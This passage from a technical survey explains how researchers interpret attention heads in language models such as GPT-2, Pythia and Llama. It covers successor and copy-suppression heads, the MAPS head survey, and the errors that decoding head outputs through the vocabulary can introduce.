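The failures with smaller digits point to a pattern the successor score misses. The head raises later items in a series more than earlier ones, so "first" promotes "third" and "fourth" as well as "second". The score records only which item ranks highest, so it can't distinguish a head that picks out the next item from one that favours all later items, with a slight preference for the nearest.

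Gould and colleagues then studied head 12.0 on real text, using 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text. At each position they replaced the head's direct effect with its average and recorded where the model's prediction got worse. Counting on accounted for 38.2% of the total benefit from the head. The head also helped predict later items in a series, repeated words and acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". A further 28.7% fitted none of these descriptions. The head is thus polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours. A list of ordered series could not have revealed that it helps predict acronyms.

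To continue a sequence, a model also has to find it in the text and pick out its last item. Lan and colleagues studied the whole task in GPT-2 small with prompts that hid a sequence among other words, such as a list of people born in February, March and April. They used 1,536 prompts each for numerals, number words and months. First they pruned the model to a small set of components that could still do the task, and then they removed one head at a time from this set. The table shows how far the gap between the right answer and the last item in the sequence fell:

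| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 9.1 is the one whose decoded output gives the next item. Removing it clearly impaired performance, but removing head 0.1 or 7.11 impaired it more for every kind of sequence. Lan and colleagues propose that head 4.4 detects adjacent members of a sequence and head 7.11 passes this information to the last position, where head 9.1 attends to the most recent item. Removing the MLP in layer 9 reduced the gap by more than 90%, and they suggest that this layer does most of the computation of the next item.

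The percentages describe the pruned set. They don't measure how much worse the full GPT-2 small would perform without head 9.1, because the full model may contain backups that soften each loss. In an experiment on Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues report that successor heads were necessary for numbered lists, where the model has to produce the next numeral itself.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

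Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is the most thoroughly checked case. Wang and colleagues had found that it lowers the score of the right name in their sentences, which looks like a defect. McDougall and colleagues studied what the head does on all kinds of text and proposed a mechanism they call copy suppression. Earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next, and the head then attends back to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

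As reported above, 84.70% of tokens in the weight-based test were among the ten lowest entries in their own rows. McDougall and colleagues then repeated the measurement on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They selected cases in which the head put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token, and decoded the head's output from that token. The token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. This checks the weight-based test unusually directly, because it applies the same scoring rule to the vectors the head actually receives. The small drop suggests that, for this head, the effective embedding is a good enough substitute for those vectors.

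McDougall and colleagues' account also requires the head to attend to the right word. To test this, they used the QK circuit, with the unembedding vector of one token on the query side, as if the model were predicting it, and effective embeddings on the key side. For 95.72% of tokens, the head's strongest match was the same token. A head that only looks for similar vectors might also pass this test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. They therefore put effective embeddings on both sides, and the match became much weaker. The head responds to a word that the model is predicting, rather than one that is merely present at the current position.

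McDougall and colleagues next sampled from the 5% of positions that accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a word from the text, the head attended to that word, and it was one of the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. They also separated the head's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later layers. Removing the direct path raised average loss by 0.0102, while removing the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. Decoding, which captures only the direct path, is therefore a reasonable way to study this particular head.

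The most demanding check was an ablation that removed everything from the head except the proposed mechanism. At each position, McDougall and colleagues kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly there, and replaced the rest with averages. They then kept only the part of each remaining output that lowers the source token's own score. In the example, this leaves little except the part of the vector from "love" that makes "love" less likely.

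They compared the model's predictions with this reduced head to its normal predictions, using KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. As a baseline, they replaced the head's entire direct effect with its average. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $D_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average divergence with the reduced head and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the average divergence under the baseline. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2%, and restricting only the output gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes. Some of this is probably suppression of related forms, such as the plural, which the ablation discards because it keeps only the effect on the exact token.

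How well the mechanism explains the head depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues also calculated the share using the model's loss, and got 82% for the average change. The share fell to 45% when they counted the size of every change in loss, regardless of direction. The head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, and the mechanism explains the unhelpful cases less well.

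The same ablation also recovered more than 50% for many heads in layers 9 to 11 that are not known to suppress anything. Head 10.7 scored higher than all of them, at 76.9%, but part of that score must come from what the procedure leaves intact in any late head.

A stricter test in the first version of the paper examined the attention half of the mechanism. McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only one kind of information on the query side, which was how strongly the model was predicting each word. This recovered only 25% of the effect. The share rose to 61% when they included related word forms and fitted a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary. Because that required about 100,000 fitted numbers, the higher share is weaker support for a simple mechanism. The researchers conclude that the head has other important functions.

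It is also unclear why a model would learn to do this. One possibility is that such heads prevent overconfidence, since training heavily penalises very confident wrong predictions. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. But McDougall and colleagues note that this could be a side effect of a head that formed to stop earlier layers from repeating words too readily.

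Copy suppression also occurs in other heads. Some heads in larger models make the token that would continue a repeated sequence less likely, even when the sequence's tokens are random. McDougall and colleagues found that the heads that do this most strongly also tend to suppress the correct name in Wang and colleagues' sentences, which suggests that both are examples of one general behaviour. They found such heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters. Llama-2 has them too, but each has a much smaller effect, perhaps because a model with more heads divides the suppression among more of them. Elhelo and Geva surveyed every head in six models and found more copying, suppressing and successor heads.

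### Suppression in Llama-2

In Llama-2, a suppression score was a good guide to groups of heads but a poor guide to single ones. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one that found the name movers) instructed Llama-2-7b-chat to complete factual statements truthfully without using a certain word. Given "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the model has to avoid the right answer if the forbidden word is "California", but can answer normally if it is "Florida". Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one.

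To find the components responsible, the researchers split the model's final vector into 1,057 parts, with one for the initial embedding, 1,024 for the attention heads and 32 for the MLP layers. They took a prompt that allowed the right answer, replaced one part with its value from the matching prompt that forbade it, and left the others unchanged. The fall in the answer's odds measures that part's direct contribution to the suppression. Replacing the top 35 parts (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) together had the same effect as replacing all 1,057.

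They then gave every head a suppression score based on its weights. The score measures how much the head changes a token's own score relative to the scores of other tokens, averaged over the vocabulary. The inputs were raw embeddings. A negative result means the head tends to suppress what it reads. The ten most important heads averaged −1.22, compared with 0.12 for the rest. These ten heads also put 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the rest.

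Individual heads fit this pattern less well. The most important one, head 18.9, put 57.1% of its attention on the forbidden word and had a score of −2.5. Head 31.27 ranked twelfth among the 35 components, but it put only 0.04% of its attention on the word and scored −0.4. Head 19.13 was not among the 35, although it attended to the forbidden word more than head 31.27 did and had a more strongly suppressive OV circuit, so a search using these two measures would have ranked it higher. Similarly, one of the three most important heads in the 13-billion-parameter model put about 1% of its attention on the word and scored only −0.5.

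*Forbidden Facts* doesn't explain how head 31.27 contributes. The head attends so little to the forbidden word that it probably reads information that earlier heads have moved to another position. A test that feeds the head bare words would miss this. The researchers could not fully reverse-engineer what determines where even one suppressing head attends, and they describe the model's mechanisms as closer to messy heuristics than to a simple algorithm.

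### Why a high score shows a capacity

The equation for a head's output shows what a word-list test leaves out. Setting layer normalisation aside, the direct effect of the word at position $j$ on the score of token $t$ is

$$a_{ij}\,(x_j\, W_{OV}\, W_U)_t$$

The test fixes $a_{ij}$ at 1 and usually reports only the rank of $t$, so it measures what the head would do with a word if it attended to nothing else. How much the head matters for a task also depends on how often it attends to that word, how large its output is, and what the rest of the model does.

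Suppose two heads have perfect copying scores because each puts every input word at the top of that word's own ranking. At full attention, the first head raises a word's logit by 10, but on a given task it gives the right word 2% of its attention, so it adds 0.2. The second head raises a word's logit by 3 at full attention, but gives the right word 60% of its attention, so it adds 1.8. The second head contributes nine times as much on this task, but neither the copying score nor the strength of the OV circuit shows this difference.

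Wang and colleagues' experiment is a real example of behaviour changing while the score stays constant. They added a sentence that repeated the right name, to confuse the heads that detect repeated names. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from less than 1%. The name movers' weights had not changed, so they could still copy any name as well as before. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, the model was wrong only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length was not the cause.

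Ablation measures a head's importance more directly, but it can underestimate it. Knocking out the name movers barely affected the answer, even though they had contributed much to it, because other heads compensated. A small drop after ablation therefore shows that the model can do the task without a head, but the model may still normally use it. Path patching to the logits avoids this particular problem because it prevents later heads from responding to the change.

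A head's unused capacity can also matter when the prompt changes. *Forbidden Facts* reports that head 27.29 of Llama-2-7b-chat tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model gave the right state for the Golden Gate Bridge 96.3% of the time. The researchers then changed the instructions to describe the model as an assistant "from California". The suppressing heads attended to "California" and suppressed it, the probability of the right answer fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top response. Replacing only the strongest suppressing head's output with its output on the original prompt made "California" the top response again, at 37.3%.

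## Surveys of every head with lists of word pairs

A survey scores every head in a model on many word lists and labels the ones that pass, so researchers don't need to start with a particular head or behaviour in mind, as they did in the tests above. This can find heads that circuit studies missed, but it produces far more labels than anyone can check individually.

### Reading off the largest entries

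Dar and colleagues calculated the full table $M$ for all 384 heads of GPT-2 medium and looked at the token pairs with the largest entries. They published the top 50 pairs for a few heads that they chose by hand. In some of these heads the pairs linked parts of words, while in others they related to gender, geography, spelling, parts of speech or a particular topic. Hand-picked examples show that readable heads exist but not how common they are.

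The lists also have the two faults that Elhelo and Geva pointed out: tokens with long vectors dominate them, and the same few input words can take up a whole list.

### Twenty relations in six models

Elhelo and Geva's own method, published in December 2024, is called MAPS, short for Mapping Attention head ParameterS. One half of it begins with a relation between words and scores every head on it. The relations fall into four categories:

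- Algorithmic: copying a word, copying a name, giving a word's first or last letter, and giving the following year.
- Knowledge: linking a country to its capital or language, an object to its class ("tiger" to "animal"), a product to its company, and a job to its workplace ("chef" to "kitchen").
- Linguistic: comparatives, superlatives, pronouns, past tenses, antonyms, synonyms, compounds and homophones.
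- Translation: English to French and English to Spanish.

The pairs came from Wikidata, a word-frequency list, earlier datasets and ChatGPT. Elhelo and Geva dropped any relation left with 30 or fewer single-token pairs. The translation tests had enough pairs only for the Llama-3.1 models.

A head counts as implementing a relation if its top-k hit rate reaches 15%. The random matrices described earlier almost never reached this level, so a head is unlikely to reach it by chance. But 15% is still a low threshold for labelling a head. The list for Pythia has 32 countries, so a head is labelled "country to capital" if it gets five of them right, even though it may do something else with the other 27.

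A different threshold would change the map of the heads. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) halved or doubled its thresholds, between 7% and 35% of the labels changed, although it assigned roles from attention statistics instead of word pairs.

The table gives the number of heads that passed for six of the relations:

| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
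| Name copying | 71 | 23 | 3 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 31 | 5 | 26 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 28 | 8 | 25 |
| Word to first letter | 4 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Word to antonym | 12 | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Word to homophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-2 xl has 1,200 heads and Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120, so a far smaller share of the larger model's heads copy names. The difference is greater for copying words in general, where 35 heads passed in GPT-2 xl and one in Llama-3.1 70B. The best copying head in the Llama model had a hit rate of only 22%, compared with 52% in GPT-2 xl, even though Elhelo and Geva used a more lenient $k$ to allow for Llama's larger vocabulary.

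Elhelo and Geva argue that different models encode relations to similar degrees, because the best head for a given relation scores about the same in each. The scores for capitals mostly support this. The best head scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in GPT-2 xl, two Pythia models and Llama-3.1 70B, but only 0.49 in Llama-3.1 8B. The scores for copying fit the claim less well.

Many heads received several labels. Among heads that passed at least one test, 38% in GPT-2 xl had relations from more than one category, compared with 29% in Microsoft's Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. Smaller models may have to fit more functions into each head. These shares are minimums, since a head with a single label could do other things that the 20 relations don't cover. Between 20% and 36% of the labelled heads suppressed the expected word for at least one relation.

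In the Llama models, the labels are also not fully independent, because groups of heads share key and value matrices (grouped-query attention). Heads in a group therefore compress their input in the same way and differ only in how they write it back. Elhelo and Geva found that such heads often promote or suppress the same relation.

The survey's labels for GPT-2 small can be compared with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already described. The survey labelled all three of the circuit's name movers as name copiers, and both of the heads that lower the correct name's score as name suppressors. It also labelled 21 other heads as name copiers, for a total of 24 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues had classed six of those 21 as backup name movers. The survey missed one of their other backups.

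### Asking GPT-4o for a description

A fixed set of relations can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to include, so the other half of MAPS starts from the head instead. Elhelo and Geva used the strength ratio described earlier to find the 30 tokens on which a head acts most strongly, and listed the top five outputs for each. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to describe any pattern or answer "Unclear".

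The survey covered all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Head 16.11 of Pythia 6.9B maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Head 15.3 maps historical names to years, such as "Roosevelt" to "1943" and "1941". Head 26.2 of GPT-2 xl maps science fiction words to related ones, such as "Klingon" to "starship". Testing the heads only for the 20 relations would have missed these patterns.

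GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads overall. The share was 60% to 96% per layer in the middle and upper layers, and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Most of the heads labelled with any of the 20 relations were also in the middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads may not yet work in terms of output words.

That can't explain the drop at the end of the model, where a head's output is closest to the unembedding and should be easiest to decode. The drop may occur because GPT-4o saw only the words each head promotes. A head that mainly suppresses words, such as 10.7 or 11.10 in GPT-2 small, could then appear to have no pattern.

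Elhelo and Geva also measured how the tables change with depth. They recorded each head's top output for every token in the vocabulary and counted the different outputs. The number generally fell through the layers, with a slight rise at the end, so later heads send many inputs to a smaller set of words. They also measured how unevenly a head's strength is spread over input tokens. Early layers were the most uneven, meaning their heads act strongly on a narrow set of inputs. A list of a hundred common words could easily miss that set, so a blank result for an early head may partly reflect the choice of words.

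Choosing words by how strongly a head responds to them also introduces a bias, probably toward words with specific meanings. The lists given to GPT-4o contained words such as "Klingon", "Napoleon" and "mandibular", and Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They measured how far each of 800 words shifted a model's answers to 150 questions. Words with more specific meanings shifted the answers more, and heads also tended to write more strongly for such words. A description based on a head's 30 strongest inputs may therefore reveal little about what the head does with "of" or "house".

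Elhelo and Geva also had five graduate students check GPT-4o's answers for 272 heads. A student looked at the 30 words, their outputs and GPT-4o's description, then judged whether a pattern held for at least 20 of the words. The students agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time on whether a pattern existed. Where they saw one, GPT-4o had described a pattern 95% of the time, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

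In 87% of the errors, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the student could not see. These figures imply that the students saw a pattern in roughly half of the heads and that about a quarter of the patterns GPT-4o described were not there. The percentages by layer are therefore probably too high. The students' count may also be too high, because they had GPT-4o's description in front of them, and a theme is easier to see once it has been suggested.

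### Do the scores match a head's output in a prompt?

To test the relation scores, Elhelo and Geva put each input word into four short prompts, such as "This is a document about England". They decoded every head's output at the word's position and calculated the same top-k hit rate. For each relation, they then correlated the scores from the weights with the scores from the prompts across all the heads in a model.

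They did this twice. In one version, the head could attend only to the word itself. In the other, it attended as it normally would. The word's vector had passed through the earlier layers of the full prompt in both cases, so only this head's own attention differed. The table shows the correlation with attention restricted to the word, followed by the correlation with normal attention:

| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-2 xl |
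|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.88 |
| Name copying | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.62 | 0.97, 0.70 |
| Copying | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.88, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.65 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.67 | 0.96, 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67, 0.36 | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.20 |

With restricted attention, the correlations are mostly high, which is good evidence that the input vectors used in the weight-based test are close enough to the real ones. With normal attention, the results depend on the relation and the model. Scores for capitals remain high in every model. Scores for copying remain high in Llama-3.1 8B but fall by about half in Pythia 6.9B, where a head that can copy a word often attends to something else.

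Even a high correlation is weaker evidence for a single head's label than it may seem. Almost all heads score near zero on any given relation, in the weights and in prompts, and this agreement alone raises the correlation. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 heads have a weight-based score of 0.8 and the rest have zero. In prompts, five of the ten also score 0.8, and every other head scores zero. The correlation is then 0.71, which Elhelo and Geva would class as strong, although half of the labels fail in prompts.

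A high correlation doesn't show that any head implements the relation either. For homophones in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation with restricted attention is 0.85, but all the heads do badly, and the best gets only 8% of the pairs right.

Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small shows how a head's label can depend on the prompt used to test it. Its name-copying score is 0.88 when computed from the weights. In the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, the score is only 0.23, low enough that someone who tested only this prompt would have rejected the name-copying label. In a prompt that lists names, each with an arrow to a copy of itself, the score is 0.92, which supports the label.

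### Removing the heads with the highest scores

A correlation with a head's output also doesn't show whether the model uses that output. Elhelo and Geva therefore tested whether models could still correctly complete prompts such as "The capital of France is" without the heads that scored highest on the relation. They removed heads in order of score, starting with the highest, by setting their outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt. They removed up to 150 heads in most models, stopping sooner if no heads with a score above zero remained or accuracy reached zero.

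There were two comparisons. In one, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. In the other, they removed the high-scoring heads but tested the model on different relations, called control tasks. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B, with the number of heads that had passed the 15% threshold added for comparison:

| Relation | Heads above 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
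|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Following year | 22 | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Country to language | 30 | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Name copying | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

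Without the 75 heads for capitals, the model never named the right city, but it did as well as before on the control tasks. The heads for comparatives were less specific, since removing them also cut accuracy on the control tasks by about a third. In GPT-2 xl, the heads that link objects to classes were barely specific. Removing them lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.32 on that relation and from 0.71 to 0.41 on the control task.

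The effects were often weaker in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 19 heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22. But removing 54 heads for translation into Spanish slightly improved the translations, from 0.94 to 0.97, and removing 35 pronoun heads changed nothing. For 9 of the 11 relations in this model, the loss was still larger than in both comparisons. In the 70B model, removing the 133 highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy on languages only from 0.96 to 0.90. Where removal does little, the experiment can't show whether the labels are wrong or whether other heads and the MLP layers can do the same job.

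Removing heads also tests them in groups, which are much larger than the sets of labelled heads. Of the 150 heads removed for copying in Pythia 12B, only nine had passed the threshold. For capitals, 31 of the 75 heads removed were labelled. A total loss of accuracy shows that accuracy depends on some heads in the group, but the head ranked 60th, or even 10th, may contribute nothing.

Removing one head at a time would be inconclusive because other heads can compensate, as they did for the name movers. It would be better to measure a head's direct effect on the right answer, or to see whether putting it back restores some of the lost accuracy. Doing this for every label would take up much of the time that a survey saves.

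### What a table of word pairs leaves out

Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that MAPS leaves out the QK circuit and the bias terms, and that it can't represent operations that can't be expressed as pairs of tokens, such as idioms and positional features. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token, whatever that token is, performs a clear and useful function that no list of word pairs describes.

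Weights also give some information about the QK half, at least in the first layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) splits the first-layer attention score into terms that depend on the tokens, their positions or both, and compares the resulting predictions with attention on ordinary web text. The prediction from position matched for head 7, which attends mostly to nearby tokens. It failed for head 1, because that head's strong preference for tokens identical to the current one outweighed the effect of position. A prediction from one term can therefore be wrong even when the term is correct.

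Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measure attention by running the model over a large body of text. For each head, they average how much attention each type of token gives to each other type, and what the head writes as a result. This produces another table of word pairs for each head, which also includes how often the head uses each pair.

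They then tested how much of a model such tables can replace by substituting the averages for the actual behaviour of every head in Pythia models of three sizes. Early in training, this left the models' loss on real text unchanged. The substitution began to raise the loss at around the time the models learned to continue repeated sequences, and the increase grew afterwards. A fixed table of word pairs therefore misses part of what heads do in a fully trained model, even when the table takes attention into account.

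### Comparing heads without a vocabulary

Another approach is to compare heads with each other instead of with words. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier for its way of finding words associated with a head, uses the fact that each head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to only 64 of the 768 dimensions in the residual stream. If an earlier head writes to the same dimensions that a later head reads, the two can communicate. The overlap is

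$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two 64-dimensional spaces, matched so that the closest directions come first. The value is 64 if the spaces are identical and 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. Two random spaces of this size have an average overlap of $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

The paper tested this on 36 heads with known roles, mostly from the sentences about Mary and John. What S-inhibition head 8.10 writes overlapped strongly with what name mover 9.6 and two of its backups use for their queries. Wang and colleagues had found the same route by path patching. Head 4.7's weights overlapped with those of many other heads, and it turned out to attend mainly from each position to itself.

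The measure averaged 0.395 at picking out the 36 known heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order would score roughly 0.25. An older measure from Elhage and colleagues, which gives more weight to the directions in which a head acts strongly, scored 0.265. But in comparisons between what one head writes and what another moves, the new measure scored only 0.289, while two other similarity measures scored above 0.4.

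Overlap shows which heads could exchange information, but not what information, and the paper says the measure does not identify a head's function. Looking at the tokens associated with a head helps only a little. Many of the tokens most closely associated with head 10.6 concern politics, but it is unclear whether the head makes those tokens more likely. The researchers tried to find out by averaging heads' outputs over web text, but got no meaningful interpretation.

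Heads with the same role need not overlap either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads by weighting each direction by how much real data varies along it, so that unused dimensions count for little. It reports that heads that attend to the previous token read from and write to separate parts of the residual stream. A label such as "previous-token head" could cover several heads that carry different information.

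Other researchers divide up the head itself. Singular value decomposition rewrites a head's OV matrix as a sum of simple parts, at most 64 in GPT-2 small. Each part has one direction it reads, one direction it writes and a number for its strength. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies this to head 9.6 and finds separate directions for distinguishing meanings, marking important entities and starting a sequence. The head's copy score of over 95% on names does not reveal this division. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the same decomposition on CLIP, which matches images with text, also without running any data through the model.

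Cho and colleagues take this approach furthest as an alternative to labels. They object that researchers keep naming heads without learning how the heads relate to each other. In ten models, they decompose each head's QK and OV matrices, treat the resulting directions as features of the residual stream at the head's layer, and describe them automatically. They use the directions to place every head in a continuous space, where heads that work in similar ways lie close together. Because the descriptions don't depend on the unembedding, the approach could in principle describe the early heads that MAPS mostly leaves unlabeled.

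## Decoding errors: early layers and frequent words

Elhelo and Geva found few readable patterns in early heads, but a head with unreadable output may still write information for later layers in a form that vocabulary decoding misses. Decoding can also show a pattern that has little to do with the head, because some tokens tend to rank high no matter which vector one decodes.

### Output meant for later layers

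Vocabulary decoding assumes that a head's output is already in the coordinates that the unembedding expects. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption basis alignment and consider it the method's main limitation. It often holds for the residual stream, but they warn that it may be less accurate for the separate outputs of attention and MLP layers, and for models that rotate their vectors a lot between layers. A decoded list therefore approximates only the information that the final layer could read out linearly.

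The model with four tokens from the earlier worked example shows what can go wrong. Give each token a third number that is always zero, so that "cat" is (1, −1, 0) and "cats" is (1, 1, 0). The unembedding now ignores the third number, but later layers can still use it. Suppose an early head writes a 1 there whenever a plural should come next, plus a little noise, for a total of (0.02, −0.01, 1). A later layer then adds the third number to the second, which gives (0.02, 0.99, 1). The scores before and after that layer are:

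| Token | Head's output decoded directly | Decoded after the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.03 | −0.97 |
| cats | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| dog | −0.01 | −1.01 |
| dogs | −0.03 | 0.97 |

The head makes plurals more likely, but direct decoding ranks a singular noun first, entirely because of the noise. A researcher who reports only ranks would not notice how small the scores are, and the strength ratio would not help either, since the output vector has a length of about 1. A long output vector with nearly equal scores is the warning sign.

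The logit lens produced puzzling results in early layers from the start. In the 48-layer GPT-2 model, *interpreting GPT* found that these layers sometimes decoded to simple guesses about the next word and sometimes to nonsense such as "Garland". They almost never decoded to the input word. These results suggested that the model discards its input immediately and works on predictions from then on.

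But the model could still copy words. Given a text that used "plasma" once and then repeated the phrase leading up to it, GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, although the word reached the top of the decoded ranking only in the last few layers. The information must have been somewhere in the model before then. It may have been at the position where the model made the prediction, in a form the decoding missed, or a late head could have copied it from the first "plasma".

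After suggestions from readers, nostalgebraist also measured the rank of the input word at each layer. Input words often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of a vocabulary of 50,257, and the first "plasma" stayed unusually high. A rank of 500 is within the top 1% of the vocabulary, but a top-10 test counts it as a miss. Some of the apparent loss of the input therefore came from looking only at the top of the list.

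An early head with an unreadable row has to be tested another way, such as by ablation or path patching. Such heads can matter a great deal. In Lan and colleagues' pruned model, removing head 0.1 did more damage than removing head 9.1, whose output decodes to the next item in a sequence.

### Decoding the bare embedding

A good way to check the decoder is to give it a token's embedding without passing it through any head. In GPT-2, the input token almost always ranks first. But one researcher reports that in GPT-Neo, a family of openly released models with a similar design, decoding any embedding returns the same token, the one with the longest vector.

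The cause is a large component that all GPT-Neo embeddings share. In one measurement, the embedding vectors had an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector had a length of 11. The average cosine similarity between two token embeddings was 0.93, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. Subtracting the mean vector from every embedding reduced the similarity in GPT-Neo to 0.0024.

To see how this affects decoding, write the embedding of token $s$ as $c + u_s$, where $c$ is the shared component and $u_s$ is what distinguishes the token. If the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the score of token $t$ is

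$$(c + u_s)\cdot(c + u_t) = \left(c\cdot c + u_s\cdot c\right) + c\cdot u_t + u_s\cdot u_t$$

The part in brackets is the same for every output token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Only the last term links the input to the output. The middle term depends only on the output token. Because $c$ is so long, the middle term can outweigh the last one, and then the same token ranks first for every input.

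Suppose a head passes its input through unchanged. In GPT-2, it would score close to 100% for copying. In GPT-Neo, one token would rank first in every row, so the head would score zero on a list of 100 words, or 1% if that token were on the list. It would also score low with the signs reversed, so it would not look like a suppressing head either. A researcher who compared the two models might conclude that only GPT-2 has copying heads, although the heads do the same thing.

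The GPT-2 result also means that weak copying can look strong. A head might write 1% of its input vector and put the rest of its output in directions the unembedding largely ignores. The input word could still rank first when the output is decoded, because the rest of the output barely affects the word scores. If the 1% had a minus sign, it would look like suppression, so a head that only clears space in the residual stream for later layers could get a high suppression score.

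Subtracting the mean embedding from each input removes the problem in the equation above. With $u_s$ as the input, the score becomes $u_s\cdot c + u_s\cdot u_t$, and only the second term varies between output tokens. The corresponding step for a head is to average the rows for many input words and subtract that average from each row. This leaves the part of the output that depends on the input word. The original rows are also worth keeping, because a head may really raise the same few tokens whatever it attends to, and the subtraction would remove that effect.

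The problem with GPT-Neo goes beyond its embeddings. The same researcher points to a 2021 notebook by nostalgebraist, in which the logit lens gives very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last in the smallest model, although some layers are readable in larger ones. Decoding reportedly works better when the decoder includes the final layer. This fits the idea that GPT-Neo converts its vectors into the unembedding's coordinates only at the end. If so, a weight-based test would decode almost all of its heads in the wrong coordinates.

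### Long vectors and frequent tokens

A token's score is the product of the length of the vector being decoded (here, the head's output), the length of the token's unembedding vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. A token with a long unembedding vector therefore ranks near the top when the head's output points even roughly in its direction, and near the bottom when the output points away.

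Suppose we add the token "zoo", with the vector (3, 0), to the original two-number version of the worked example, and test a head that passes its input through unchanged. For "cat", the input word scores 2 but "zoo" scores 3, and the same happens for "cats". For "dog" and "dogs", the input word comes first and "zoo" comes last, with a score of −3. The head copies every word, but its top-1 copying score is 50%. A researcher might also wrongly conclude that the head links cats to zoos and suppresses "zoo" after "dog" and "dogs".

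Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector restores the correct 100%. This helps check whether length produced a pattern, but it can't replace the original score, because the model doesn't divide by length. In the model, "zoo" would gain more from this head than "cat" would.

GPT-2's final normalisation step adds a bias to every decoded vector, which the next section explains. This bias is a better explanation than vector length for why common words and punctuation so often rank highest. Length doesn't explain it because function words tend to have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2. An experiment described below found a correlation of 0.656 between the bias and the logarithm of a token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens, so common tokens start with an advantage.

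This advantage matters more for a single head than for the whole residual stream, because one head's output is usually much smaller. If the bias puts a comma 2 logits ahead of "cats" and the head raises "cats" by 0.5 but leaves the comma unchanged, the comma still ranks higher. The bias is not part of the head's output, so a researcher measuring the head's own effect should leave it out.

### Decoders trained to match the model's output

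If early layers use different coordinates from the unembedding, one remedy is to learn a conversion. The tuned lens, a method from 2023, does this for the residual stream with a separate conversion for each layer:

$$\text{tuned}_\ell(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\text{norm}(x A_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U\right)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $A_\ell$ is a learned matrix, $b_\ell$ is a learned vector, and the norm is the model's final normalisation. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output, while the language model stays fixed.

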